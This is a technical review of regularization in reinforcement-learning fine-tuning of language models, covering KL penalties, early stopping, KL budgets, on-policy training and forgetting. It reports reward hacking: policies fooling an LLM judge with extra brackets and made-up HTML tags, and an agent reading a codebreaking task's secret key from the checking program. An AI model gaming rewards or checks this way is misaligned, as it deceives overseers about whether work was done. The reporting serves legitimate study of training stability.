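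Many reasoning recipes drop the reference altogether. According to Liu and colleagues, DAPO (2025) and papers on several related methods argue that a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of thought, so a penalty only gets in the way. Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to models that have not yet had SFT. Their own starting model could already reason at length, and they found that even a tiny penalty helped keep its outputs varied and its training stable.

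The other argument is that a program checking answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The gradient-regularization study offers a direct test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with either a program or a 1.5B language model scoring correctness. The figures are the percentage of test problems solved:

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
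|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

When the program judged the answers, removing the penalty helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the language model was the judge, removing the penalty made the larger model lose nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Policies trained without the penalty fooled this judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

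Even with a sound checking program, a model can become less accurate on some problems. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same researchers trained a 1.5B model with no penalty. Between updates 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent. Gradient regularization prevented this drop, again without a reference policy.

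Training with a learned reward may not require a reference policy either, if developers change the reward itself. Wang and colleagues' method adds a bonus to the reward to hedge against errors in the reward model, and it uses no KL penalty. Its peak score on a held-out reward model was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

Several large models are now trained without the KL penalty. The gradient-regularization paper lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, and Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, adds GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement. The paper lists Kimi K2 among models that kept a KL penalty, but Lambert writes that Moonshot's recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. The two sources are probably using the terms differently, since the penalty in Kimi K2's objective limits how far the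 policy moves in each step, not how far it moves in total.

### Drift from the sampler in agent training

The shift is clearest in agents, which take many turns using tools such as a command line. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on terminal tasks with β set to 0. Runs often collapsed after about 300 updates. Lambert, a co-author, reports without giving figures that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team left it out.

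The team instead addressed the numerical causes of instability. One program generates an agent's responses and another computes the training update, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The policy may also change several times between generating a response and being trained on it. These mismatches matter more in long tasks. Lambert reports that instability grew beyond ten turns and was absent below five.

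TMax uses a trust region called DPPO, which leaves a token out of the update when its probabilities under the generating and training policies differ by more than 0.1. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has tripled in probability and would exceed PPO's usual 20 per cent clip, but DPPO keeps it because the difference is only 0.002. A token that goes from 0.80 to 0.92 has risen by only 15 per cent, which is within PPO's clip, but DPPO leaves it out because the difference is 0.12.

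Training also became more stable when the team used higher numerical precision in the model's final layer and sampled 32 responses per task instead of 8. With more reliable infrastructure for running the tasks, a run that would otherwise collapse at 300 updates could continue smoothly to 1,000.

Without a reference, the quality of the checking programs mattered more. A language model reviewed the original tasks and flagged 76 per cent as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. After the team repaired or removed faulty tasks, the 9B model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of command-line work, rose from 59.8 to 65.6. A small manual review still found two clear cases of cheating, including one in which the agent read the secret key for a codebreaking task directly from the program. The benchmark's checks scored both attempts zero.

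The 9B model improved on the related tasks that Ivison and colleagues tested. Its score rose from 46.2 to 55.3 on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and from 72.2 to 93.3 on AIME problems attempted with access to a terminal. Both tests draw on skills that terminal training exercises, so they don't measure whether the model kept abilities that the training never used, such as translation.

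## Stopping early and setting a KL budget

A developer who drops the reference policy can still limit total drift by stopping training early. This requires no extra term in the loss and no second model in memory.

### Steps, scores and distance

The simplest rule is to fix the number of updates in advance, but the right number for one run may be wrong for the next. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using a 4-billion-parameter language model to choose the better of two stories. When this judge reasoned in writing before choosing, story quality peaked at about update 130 for an 8B policy and about update 320 for a 4B policy. For two smaller policies, it peaked at around update 460, near the end of the run.

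A second rule is to score saved checkpoints on held-out prompts and keep the best. The score has to come from something other than the training reward, which can keep rising during over-optimization. Raychev and colleagues used a separate 32B judge. Across eight configurations, the final policy was on average 60 Elo points below the run's peak when the training judge answered directly, and 130 below when it reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, the peak checkpoint would win about 59 and 68 per cent of comparisons with the final one, respectively. Some of that gap is luck, because the highest of about 47 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

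The third rule sets a limit, often called a KL budget, on KL from the starting policy. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20, because larger values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The budget has to account for response length, since KL adds up over tokens. A KL of 8 nats over a 24-token continuation is 0.33 nats per token, and a 400-token answer at the same rate would reach 133 nats.

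Wang and colleagues note that the KL-penalised objective, with a suitable coefficient, is the Lagrangian form of maximising reward within a KL limit. In the earlier example with three responses, the optimum at β = 0.2 had an average reward of 1.83 and a divergence of 3.58 nats, and no policy within 3.58 nats can have a higher average reward. This holds only for fully optimised policies, so a run that passes 3.58 nats partway through training may have a much lower average reward at that point.

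### Steering toward a target KL

Fixing β does not fix the budget. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 at OpenAI and found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen target:

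e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, the measured KL is 12 and β is 0.05. The relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent to 0.051. If the KL were 7.2 nats, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall by 1 per cent to 0.0495. No single adjustment exceeds 2 per cent, so doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments.

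Unlike early stopping, the controller lets training continue and pulls the policy back when it overshoots. This can lower the reward, as it began to do partway through a PPO run with an adaptive controller described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023). The paper attributes the drop to the policy having moved so far that the penalty came to dominate the reward. According to Lambert, recipes that keep a KL penalty have since gone back to a small fixed β.

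### Gold and proxy rewards

Choosing a budget requires knowing how true quality changes with KL, but human ratings are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint of many runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6B reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained a 1.2B policy against each proxy with PPO, in most runs with no KL penalty, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

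The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gain in gold score fits the curve

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a governs the early gain and b how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the KL is 20 nats. It falls to 1.10 at 80 nats and to nothing at 148. For any a and b, the whole gain is gone once the KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The curve cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

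Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so a policy could move further before its gold score peaked. Policy size mattered less, since a 6B policy and the 1.2B one peaked at almost the same KL, although the 6B policy's gold score rose less. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so doubling the updates used about four times as much KL.

A budget found for one training method may not suit another. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than this to improve the gold score, and it also reached a far higher KL before it over-optimized.

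Retraining the proxy on new responses extends the budget. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds with a new proxy each time, Gao and colleagues predict an extra gain of b·d·log k, provided a and b stay the same and the distances add up. In the example above, three rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 3.76. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated this process with a gold model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was most robust, though it left less room for optimization.

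### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2B parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, an effect they describe as "akin to early stopping". The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. At any given KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

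They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. All the reported experiments used prompts like InstructGPT's. The gold model also can't reveal errors in the human labels it was trained on.

Stopping early takes less compute than the penalty and gives the same gold score, but this makes the penalty redundant only if, first, the gold score measures everything worth keeping. The gold model scores responses to instructions, and the study did not test whether the policies could still translate or do arithmetic. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) did test retained abilities, comparing its own method, CFPO, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that judges each response against others to the same prompt. RLOO raised the reward quickly and then levelled off, while CFPO raised it slowly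 and steadily. On tests of the base model's abilities, including HellaSwag, CFPO lost only 4 to 5 per cent and RLOO lost more. Two runs with similar rewards can therefore retain different amounts of the base model's abilities.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also points out that the penalised model must have learned something different from the unpenalised one, because it reached a higher proxy score at the same KL. The paper treats how a model generalises as a separate question from how much reward it earns, but still expects little difference in practice. One possible difference is in changes that increase KL without affecting the reward, such as a habit of wording that the reward model ignores. A KL penalty pushes these changes back, whereas early stopping keeps any that have built up.

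The unpenalised runs were still restrained, because PPO limits the size of each policy update. Gao and colleagues note that this limit makes KL from the starting policy grow much more slowly. They did not know why it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. They compared the update limit alone with the limit plus a penalty, so their results can't show what happens with neither.

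Limiting the size of each policy update does not always prevent over-optimization. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. Every such run with the 2.8B model over-optimized and failed to beat the SFT model. Narrowing PPO's clip range from the usual 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent this. The bonus may have contributed, since it rewards a policy for making its own responses less likely. Reversing its sign stopped the over-optimization in the 1B model, but not in the 2.8B model. However, even in runs with a KL penalty too weak to prevent over-optimization, each update remained small.

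The same experiments cast doubt on using one KL budget for every model. The 1B and 6.9B models tolerated amounts of KL at which the 2.8B model had severely over-optimized, whereas Gao's two policies peaked at nearly the same KL. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed, so some of this difference could be chance.

### Later tests of the equivalence

The clearest exception comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In its AlpacaFarm experiments, every method had early stopping based on the win rate during training. If stopping could replace the penalty, runs with and without one should have done equally well:

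| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | Early stopping only | Early stopping and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |

The figures are percentages of comparisons won against a reference response. For the smallest model, early stopping prevented harm but left no gain. The researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the best, which gave the penalty more chances to do well, but its lead is large at every model size.

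The training algorithm may explain the disagreement with Gao. These runs made one update per batch, so the policy being updated was always the one that had generated the responses, and PPO's clipping had no effect. Without that implicit restraint, an explicit penalty matters more. However, the experiment did not compare policies at equal KL, so it is more direct evidence against the practical advice to drop the penalty than against Gao's curve.

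The paper's reference resets, described in the previous section, do affect the curve of gold score against KL. For the Pythia 1B model, resets beat every fixed penalty on this curve, so KL alone did not determine the gold score.

Raychev and colleagues varied β from 0.1 down to 0.002 in a version of DPO that samples new responses during training. The lowest β gave the highest-rated stories, with the 32B judge's peak rating rising from 357 to 1,122 Elo points as the recorded KL rose from 0.061 to 0.887. This would fit Gao's account if the runs ended before the peak of the curve. But the KL values were smoothed, and Raychev and colleagues say these values do not establish a frontier or a safe threshold.

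### Two checkpoints at the same KL

Suppose a reference policy opens 20 per cent of its answers with a friendly remark and gets 95 per cent of arithmetic questions right. Arithmetic makes up a tenth of the training prompts. One checkpoint opens 55 per cent of its answers with a friendly remark and is otherwise unchanged. Another opens its answers as the reference does but gets every arithmetic question wrong, making the same kinds of mistake the reference occasionally made.

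The friendlier checkpoint is 0.30 nats from the reference. The damaged checkpoint is 3.0 nats away on arithmetic and zero elsewhere, which also averages 0.30, so any limit on average KL would allow both or rule out both. As in the earlier French example, the damaged checkpoint's measured KL would be zero if no training prompt involved arithmetic. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

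Measuring KL separately for each kind of prompt would show where the second model had changed, but not whether it had improved. An arithmetic test would show whether it had got better or worse at sums, but a held-out reward score might not if the reward model doesn't check them. The reward score can also miss other losses, such as a loss of variety. In one of Raychev's runs, 94 per cent of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

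KL can still serve as a warning of forgetting. Lambert cites research in which forgetting closely tracked KL on the new task. But that relationship holds on average across runs, so it can't be used to identify which ability a particular checkpoint has lost.

Early stopping works well when training makes the useful changes before the harmful ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour well outside the training task. It trained for 40 updates and saved a checkpoint every 5. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90 per cent of the final task performance and no misalignment. In the other two, stopping before misalignment appeared kept 75 and 87 per cent. Stopping early would have been an even easier choice in InstructGPT's longest run,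 because the extra training lowered benchmark scores without improving human ratings.

Sometimes a model loses an old ability before it learns the new behavior. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, accuracy on the old task collapsed within the first 150 updates on the new one. If a model loses its ability to do arithmetic by update 60 and doesn't acquire the desired tone until update 100, no checkpoint has both. Early stopping can only select a model from the training run, while weight averaging can produce one that training never reached.

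## Whether training on the model's own samples is anchor enough

The anchors described so far all add something to training, such as extra text, a penalty or a stopping rule. A rival view is that reinforcement learning limits forgetting without them because it trains on on-policy data, which are responses the model has just generated. If so, dropping the KL penalty removes less protection against forgetting than it seems to.

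### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by algebra 15 per cent of the time and by geometry 5 per cent, and gets it wrong the other 80 per cent. A checking program accepts only correct solutions. A policy trained to match the accepted solutions is always correct and uses algebra 75 per cent of the time. Its reverse KL from the starting model is −log 0.2, or 1.6 nats. SFT on other correct solutions can aim at a policy that is also always correct but further from the starting model. The distance is 3.0 nats if the solutions all use geometry, and 9.2 nats if they come from another model and are written in a way the starting model would produce once in 10,000 attempts.

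Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that the first of these is the closest possible. For any policy q that gives only correct answers, and a starting policy π_0,

KL(q || π_0) = KL( q || π_0 restricted to correct answers ) − log π_0(correct)

The last term is the same for every such q. The first term is zero only if q keeps the starting model's odds among the correct answers. The KL-penalised optimum also keeps those odds, but here there is no penalty.

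With a reward of 0 or 1, each reinforcement learning update moves the policy toward a version of itself filtered to keep only correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the fully correct policy closest to the starting one, provided the set of available policies has a certain simple geometry. The paper acknowledges that neural networks generally lack this geometry, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

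### Less forgetting at the same new score

To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts, with solutions written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured what the model retained on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

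The team trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the Pareto frontiers of the two methods. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with large drops on the old benchmarks. The trade-off was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with substantial drops on the old benchmarks. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when the team trained them on chemistry with SFT.

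A change in answer format could explain some of these losses, so the team also compared how the models represented Wikipedia paragraphs internally. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. This suggests that SFT changed more than the form of the answers.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports a similar contrast for jigsaw puzzles, chosen because they were absent from existing pretraining data. SFT taught the puzzles quickly but caused a lot of forgetting, while reinforcement learning was slower but preserved prior knowledge.

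Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting. This required far more runs than were practical with language models, so they used a small image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints saved partway through training.

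Forward KL from the original classifier, measured on the digit task, explained most of the variation in forgetting, with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL and 0.58 for the best measure of change in the weights. Models trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. In the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71.

The team also tested the explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Fewer weights changed because rounding at low numerical precision erased many small updates. At higher precision, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed just as well.

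The strongest evidence came from changing the SFT data. For each digit image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which fully correct distribution of labels was closest to the original classifier's. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. The outputs a model is trained to produce therefore seem to matter more than the training algorithm. But calculating the ideal labels was easy only because the classifier had ten possible outputs, and a language model has far too many possible responses for the same calculation.

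### Own samples or wrong answers?

GRPO differs from SFT in another way: it also trains on wrong responses, making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

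1–0 Reinforce, which is SFT on the correct responses the model has just produced, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference policy, behaved like SFT. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from the source of the responses rather than from training on wrong answers.

The paper presents this as evidence against *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), to which it attributes the view that negative examples protect a model. The 2026 version of Lai's paper gives a somewhat different explanation. When every response to a problem earns the same reward, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the model doesn't change. GRPO therefore skips problems that the model always or never solves, while SFT trains on all of them.

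The chemistry experiment tests only half of this account. 1–0 Reinforce keeps training the model on problems it always solves, apparently without harm, but like GRPO, it gives no training signal on problems the model never solves.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on seven sets of questions in turn. SFT left final accuracy an average of 10.4 points below each task's best score, and GRPO left it 2.3 points below. Their evidence for the explanation is weaker. They compared training accuracy on easy and hard problems, which doesn't measure forgetting. When they removed problems the model could not solve before training on each task, GRPO's forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5. They also used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for GRPO, which could explain part of SFT's greater forgetting.

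The same experiments show that on-policy data protect a model under some algorithms but not others. When the model reasoned before answering, ReMax, which scores each sampled response against the model's single most likely one, cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 47.5 to 35.4 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 48.3.

### How fresh the samples must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also conclude that on-policy data are the main protection. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. Gain is the rise in accuracy on the task being trained. Drop is the average fall on the others, along with a mathematics test and two safety tests. SFT used correct responses from a 70B Llama model. REINFORCE is a simpler on-policy method that uses the raw reward and does not compare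 responses with one another. Each cell shows gain, then drop, in percentage points:

| Model | Training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
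| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On MMLU and Countdown, both on-policy methods forgot almost nothing. On IFEval, SFT gained more than GRPO, so the two are not compared at equal gain. REINFORCE forgot more than GRPO on IFEval and learned less.

SFT may suppress some abilities rather than erase them. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test, fell from 41.6 per cent to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0 per cent after GRPO. The SFT model may have started answering ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles.

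Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to gain or drop, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Lai and colleagues likewise found almost the same final accuracy on their seven tasks without the penalty (59.5 per cent) as with it (60.0). But the penalty still helped with stability and with performance outside those tasks. Without it, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the team had to restart from earlier checkpoints. Accuracy with reasoning on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, fell from 86.6 to 74.2 per cent without the penalty but rose to 88.5 with it.

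Training on samples from the initial model was not enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this with Self-SFT, which generates responses once from the initial model and trains on the correct ones. Training a 1B Llama model on MMLU this way lowered its performance on other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. This is surprising because the filtered responses are samples from the distribution that Shenfeld's proof identifies as closest to the initial model. But the trained model ended 39 nats from its starting point, so it cannot have learned that distribution accurately. Two passes over a few responses per prompt may have made it far too certain of those responses. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but the model then scored lower on the target task than it did with the higher rate, even after more passes.

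Iterative-SFT generates new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts. On two Qwen models, it matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's target accuracy with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO did. Samples can therefore be somewhat out of date and still limit forgetting, which matters because generating them takes a lot of compute.

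Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a simulation that represents old and new abilities as two bell curves. Forward KL represents SFT, and reverse KL represents reinforcement learning. Forgetting is measured as the drop in overlap with the old curve, where 1 is complete overlap. If the policy is a single curve, it has to leave the old ability to reach the new one, and reverse KL forgets slightly more than forward KL (0.70 against 0.64). If the policy starts with two curves, forward KL stretches the second toward the new target and takes probability from the first, reducing the overlap by 0.12. Reverse KL moves the second curve to the target and leaves the first almost intact, but it starts to forget as well when the target is further away.

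*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* similarly proves that the disturbance to old behaviour shrinks exponentially as the old and new curves separate. However, the proof assumes that the target explicitly includes the old behaviour, as in KL-penalised reinforcement learning, so it can't explain why GRPO usually forgets so little without a penalty.

Distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities, gave a different result. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared training on the student's own responses with training on responses from elsewhere, with the KL direction and learning rate matched. The best average accuracies were 72 and 73 per cent, and the student's own responses led to more forgetting in nearly every comparison. The learning rate had a larger effect than the source of the responses. This fits Shenfeld's finding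 about what the model is trained to produce, because in distillation the teacher sets the target, which may be far from the student wherever the responses come from.

### Forgetting within one dataset

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that on-policy training can also overwrite some of a model's abilities on the task it is being trained on. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and no KL penalty on fixed sets of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and tracked the success rate on each test problem.

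The attained gain is the rise from a problem's initial success rate to its highest rate at any checkpoint, and the unrecovered loss is the fall from that peak to the final rate. A problem that starts at 20 per cent, peaks at 80 and ends at 50 has a gain of 60 points and a loss of 30. An ordinary benchmark would show only the net improvement of 30 points. To avoid overestimating the peaks, the team used half of the sampled responses to pick each peak checkpoint and the other half to measure its success rate.

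They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that replays earlier successes. It saves correct responses and adds a next-token loss on them, with a weight of 0.1, favouring problems that the model seldom solves. This resembles PPO-ptx, with the model's past successes in place of pretraining text. The accuracies are percentages, and the gains and losses are averages in points:

| Problems and model | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
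|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 23.7 | 34.4 | 28.2 | 17.5 |
| | With replay | 23.7 | 41.3 | 22.1 | 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO | 32.2 | 63.0 | 38.7 | 7.9 |
| | With replay | 32.2 | 65.2 | 37.1 | 4.1 |
| Letter-for-digit sums, Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 0.4 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 0.2 |
| | With replay | 0.4 | 58.6 | 59.9 | 1.7 |

On mathematics, replay lowered the peaks but prevented most of the later decline, so the 8B model finished 6.9 points higher. Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of the eight combinations of task and model, and raised final accuracy in seven.

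The team calls this forgetting endogenous because the model's own changes cause it, even though the set of problems stays fixed. If the success rate on a problem falls to one in a thousand, a group of 16 responses has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a correct one. GRPO then has almost nothing to reinforce, and the ability may never return. On the letter-for-digit sums, ordinary GRPO largely stopped improving within 150 steps, as the share of problems with usable signal dropped toward zero.

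To isolate the effect of this changing data, Shen and colleagues saved successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced the unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. For a 3B Llama model trained on coding, the loss fell from 12.4 points to 4.3 and final accuracy rose from 53.2 to 57.0 per cent. Because the responses were identical, the order must have caused the difference.

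A KL penalty toward the initial model was a poor substitute for replay. On mathematics, the penalised models learned less than those trained with replay and still lost more of their existing abilities. On coding, a stronger penalty preserved the model's ability to solve most of the problems it could already solve at least once in 64 attempts, but sharply limited improvement. A reference policy frozen before training also lacks the solutions the model discovers later.

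These findings are compatible with Shenfeld's, since a model can keep its average scores on unrelated benchmarks while forgetting individual problems in the subject it is being trained on. But they expose a weakness in the on-policy argument, because training on current samples reinforces only what the model still produces. The study included no model above 8B, so it is unclear how much this matters at larger scales.

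### What KL on the new task can guarantee

Shenfeld and colleagues recommend judging training methods partly by how little they change the policy, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. This measure is convenient because it requires no data from old tasks, but a correlation between it and forgetting doesn't establish that limiting the KL protects every old ability.

The correlation was weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, at 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. A 1.5B Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, with a KL of only 3.0. After GRPO on Countdown, the same model lost 0.9 points, with a KL of 34.9. KL values for different tasks are hard to compare, partly because response lengths differ, but a larger KL could accompany a smaller loss even within one task. On MMLU, ordinary SFT moved the model further than Self-SFT did, with a KL of 9.2, but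 the model lost only 11.9 points.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found a similar exception using another measure of distance between the models' outputs. Two training runs drifted almost equally far, by 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one retained 83 per cent of earlier performance and the other 95 per cent. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) explicitly assumes the link between KL and forgetting in a proof.

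Even a perfect correlation with average forgetting would not guarantee that each ability is preserved, because one benchmark score can collapse while five others hold steady. In *CFA* (2026), reinforcement learning on arithmetic with redefined operators cut a model's GSM8K score from 25.5 to 13.8.

Enforcing a low KL is also different from observing one. Shenfeld's experiment with ideal labels did change the KL deliberately, but only in a small classifier with one old task to forget. When OpenAI increased the KL penalty in its 1.3B model, the lost abilities did not return. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a large KL on the new task disrupts old knowledge. In the classifier, they found that updates with a larger KL change tended to point more directly toward worse performance on clothing, but a penalty could reduce the KL without removing that part of the update.

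A guarantee is possible if the KL is measured on the old task's prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that, for whole responses, amounts to

change in average old-task reward ≤ B √(KL_old / 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards on a prompt, and KL_old is the forward KL from the old policy to the new one on the old prompts. If the reward is 0 or 1, a KL_old of 0.02 nats rules out a fall of more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the bound is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. KL on the new prompts can stand in for KL_old only if the two tasks are close enough. In the earlier French example, KL is zero on the English prompts and very large on the French ones.

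Luo and colleagues tested this concern by training Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent image-reasoning tasks in turn. The first column below averages each task's accuracy just after the model learned it, and the second averages all five at the end:

| Method | After learning each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty on the current task | 58.7 | 52.2 |
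| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

The model forgot less with GRPO than with SFT but still lost nearly 11 points. The KL penalty helped this model somewhat, but it did not help consistently across the three model sizes in the study. With GSPO, a method similar to GRPO, the model learned more and lost 14 points.

CPO, the team's own method, adds an anchor that needs no old data. It penalises further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This cut the loss to 2.4 points and barely reduced learning. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights instead left final accuracy at 56.2 per cent, about the same as with GSPO alone.

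## Averaging the weights before and after training

CPO limits forgetting by restricting which weights can change during training. Weight averaging leaves training alone and undoes part of the change afterwards. If θ0 stands for the weights before preference training and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

θ_α = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ

An α of 0 gives the old model, 1 gives the new one, and 0.5 puts every weight halfway between its two values. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either original. A developer can try many values of α after one training run, but needs a separate run for each KL coefficient.

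Averaging also shrinks every change in the weights, regardless of which prompts it affects. In the earlier French example, a KL penalty computed on English prompts could miss the damage to translation. Averaging should reduce that damage without using French text, but it weakens the changes the developer wanted as well.

### Averaging weights is not averaging outputs

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs the sum of the two. It computes |x| with weights 1 and −1, and also with weights −1 and 1, because this only swaps the units. Averaging the outputs of these two versions therefore gives |x|, but averaging their weights makes both weights 0, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input.

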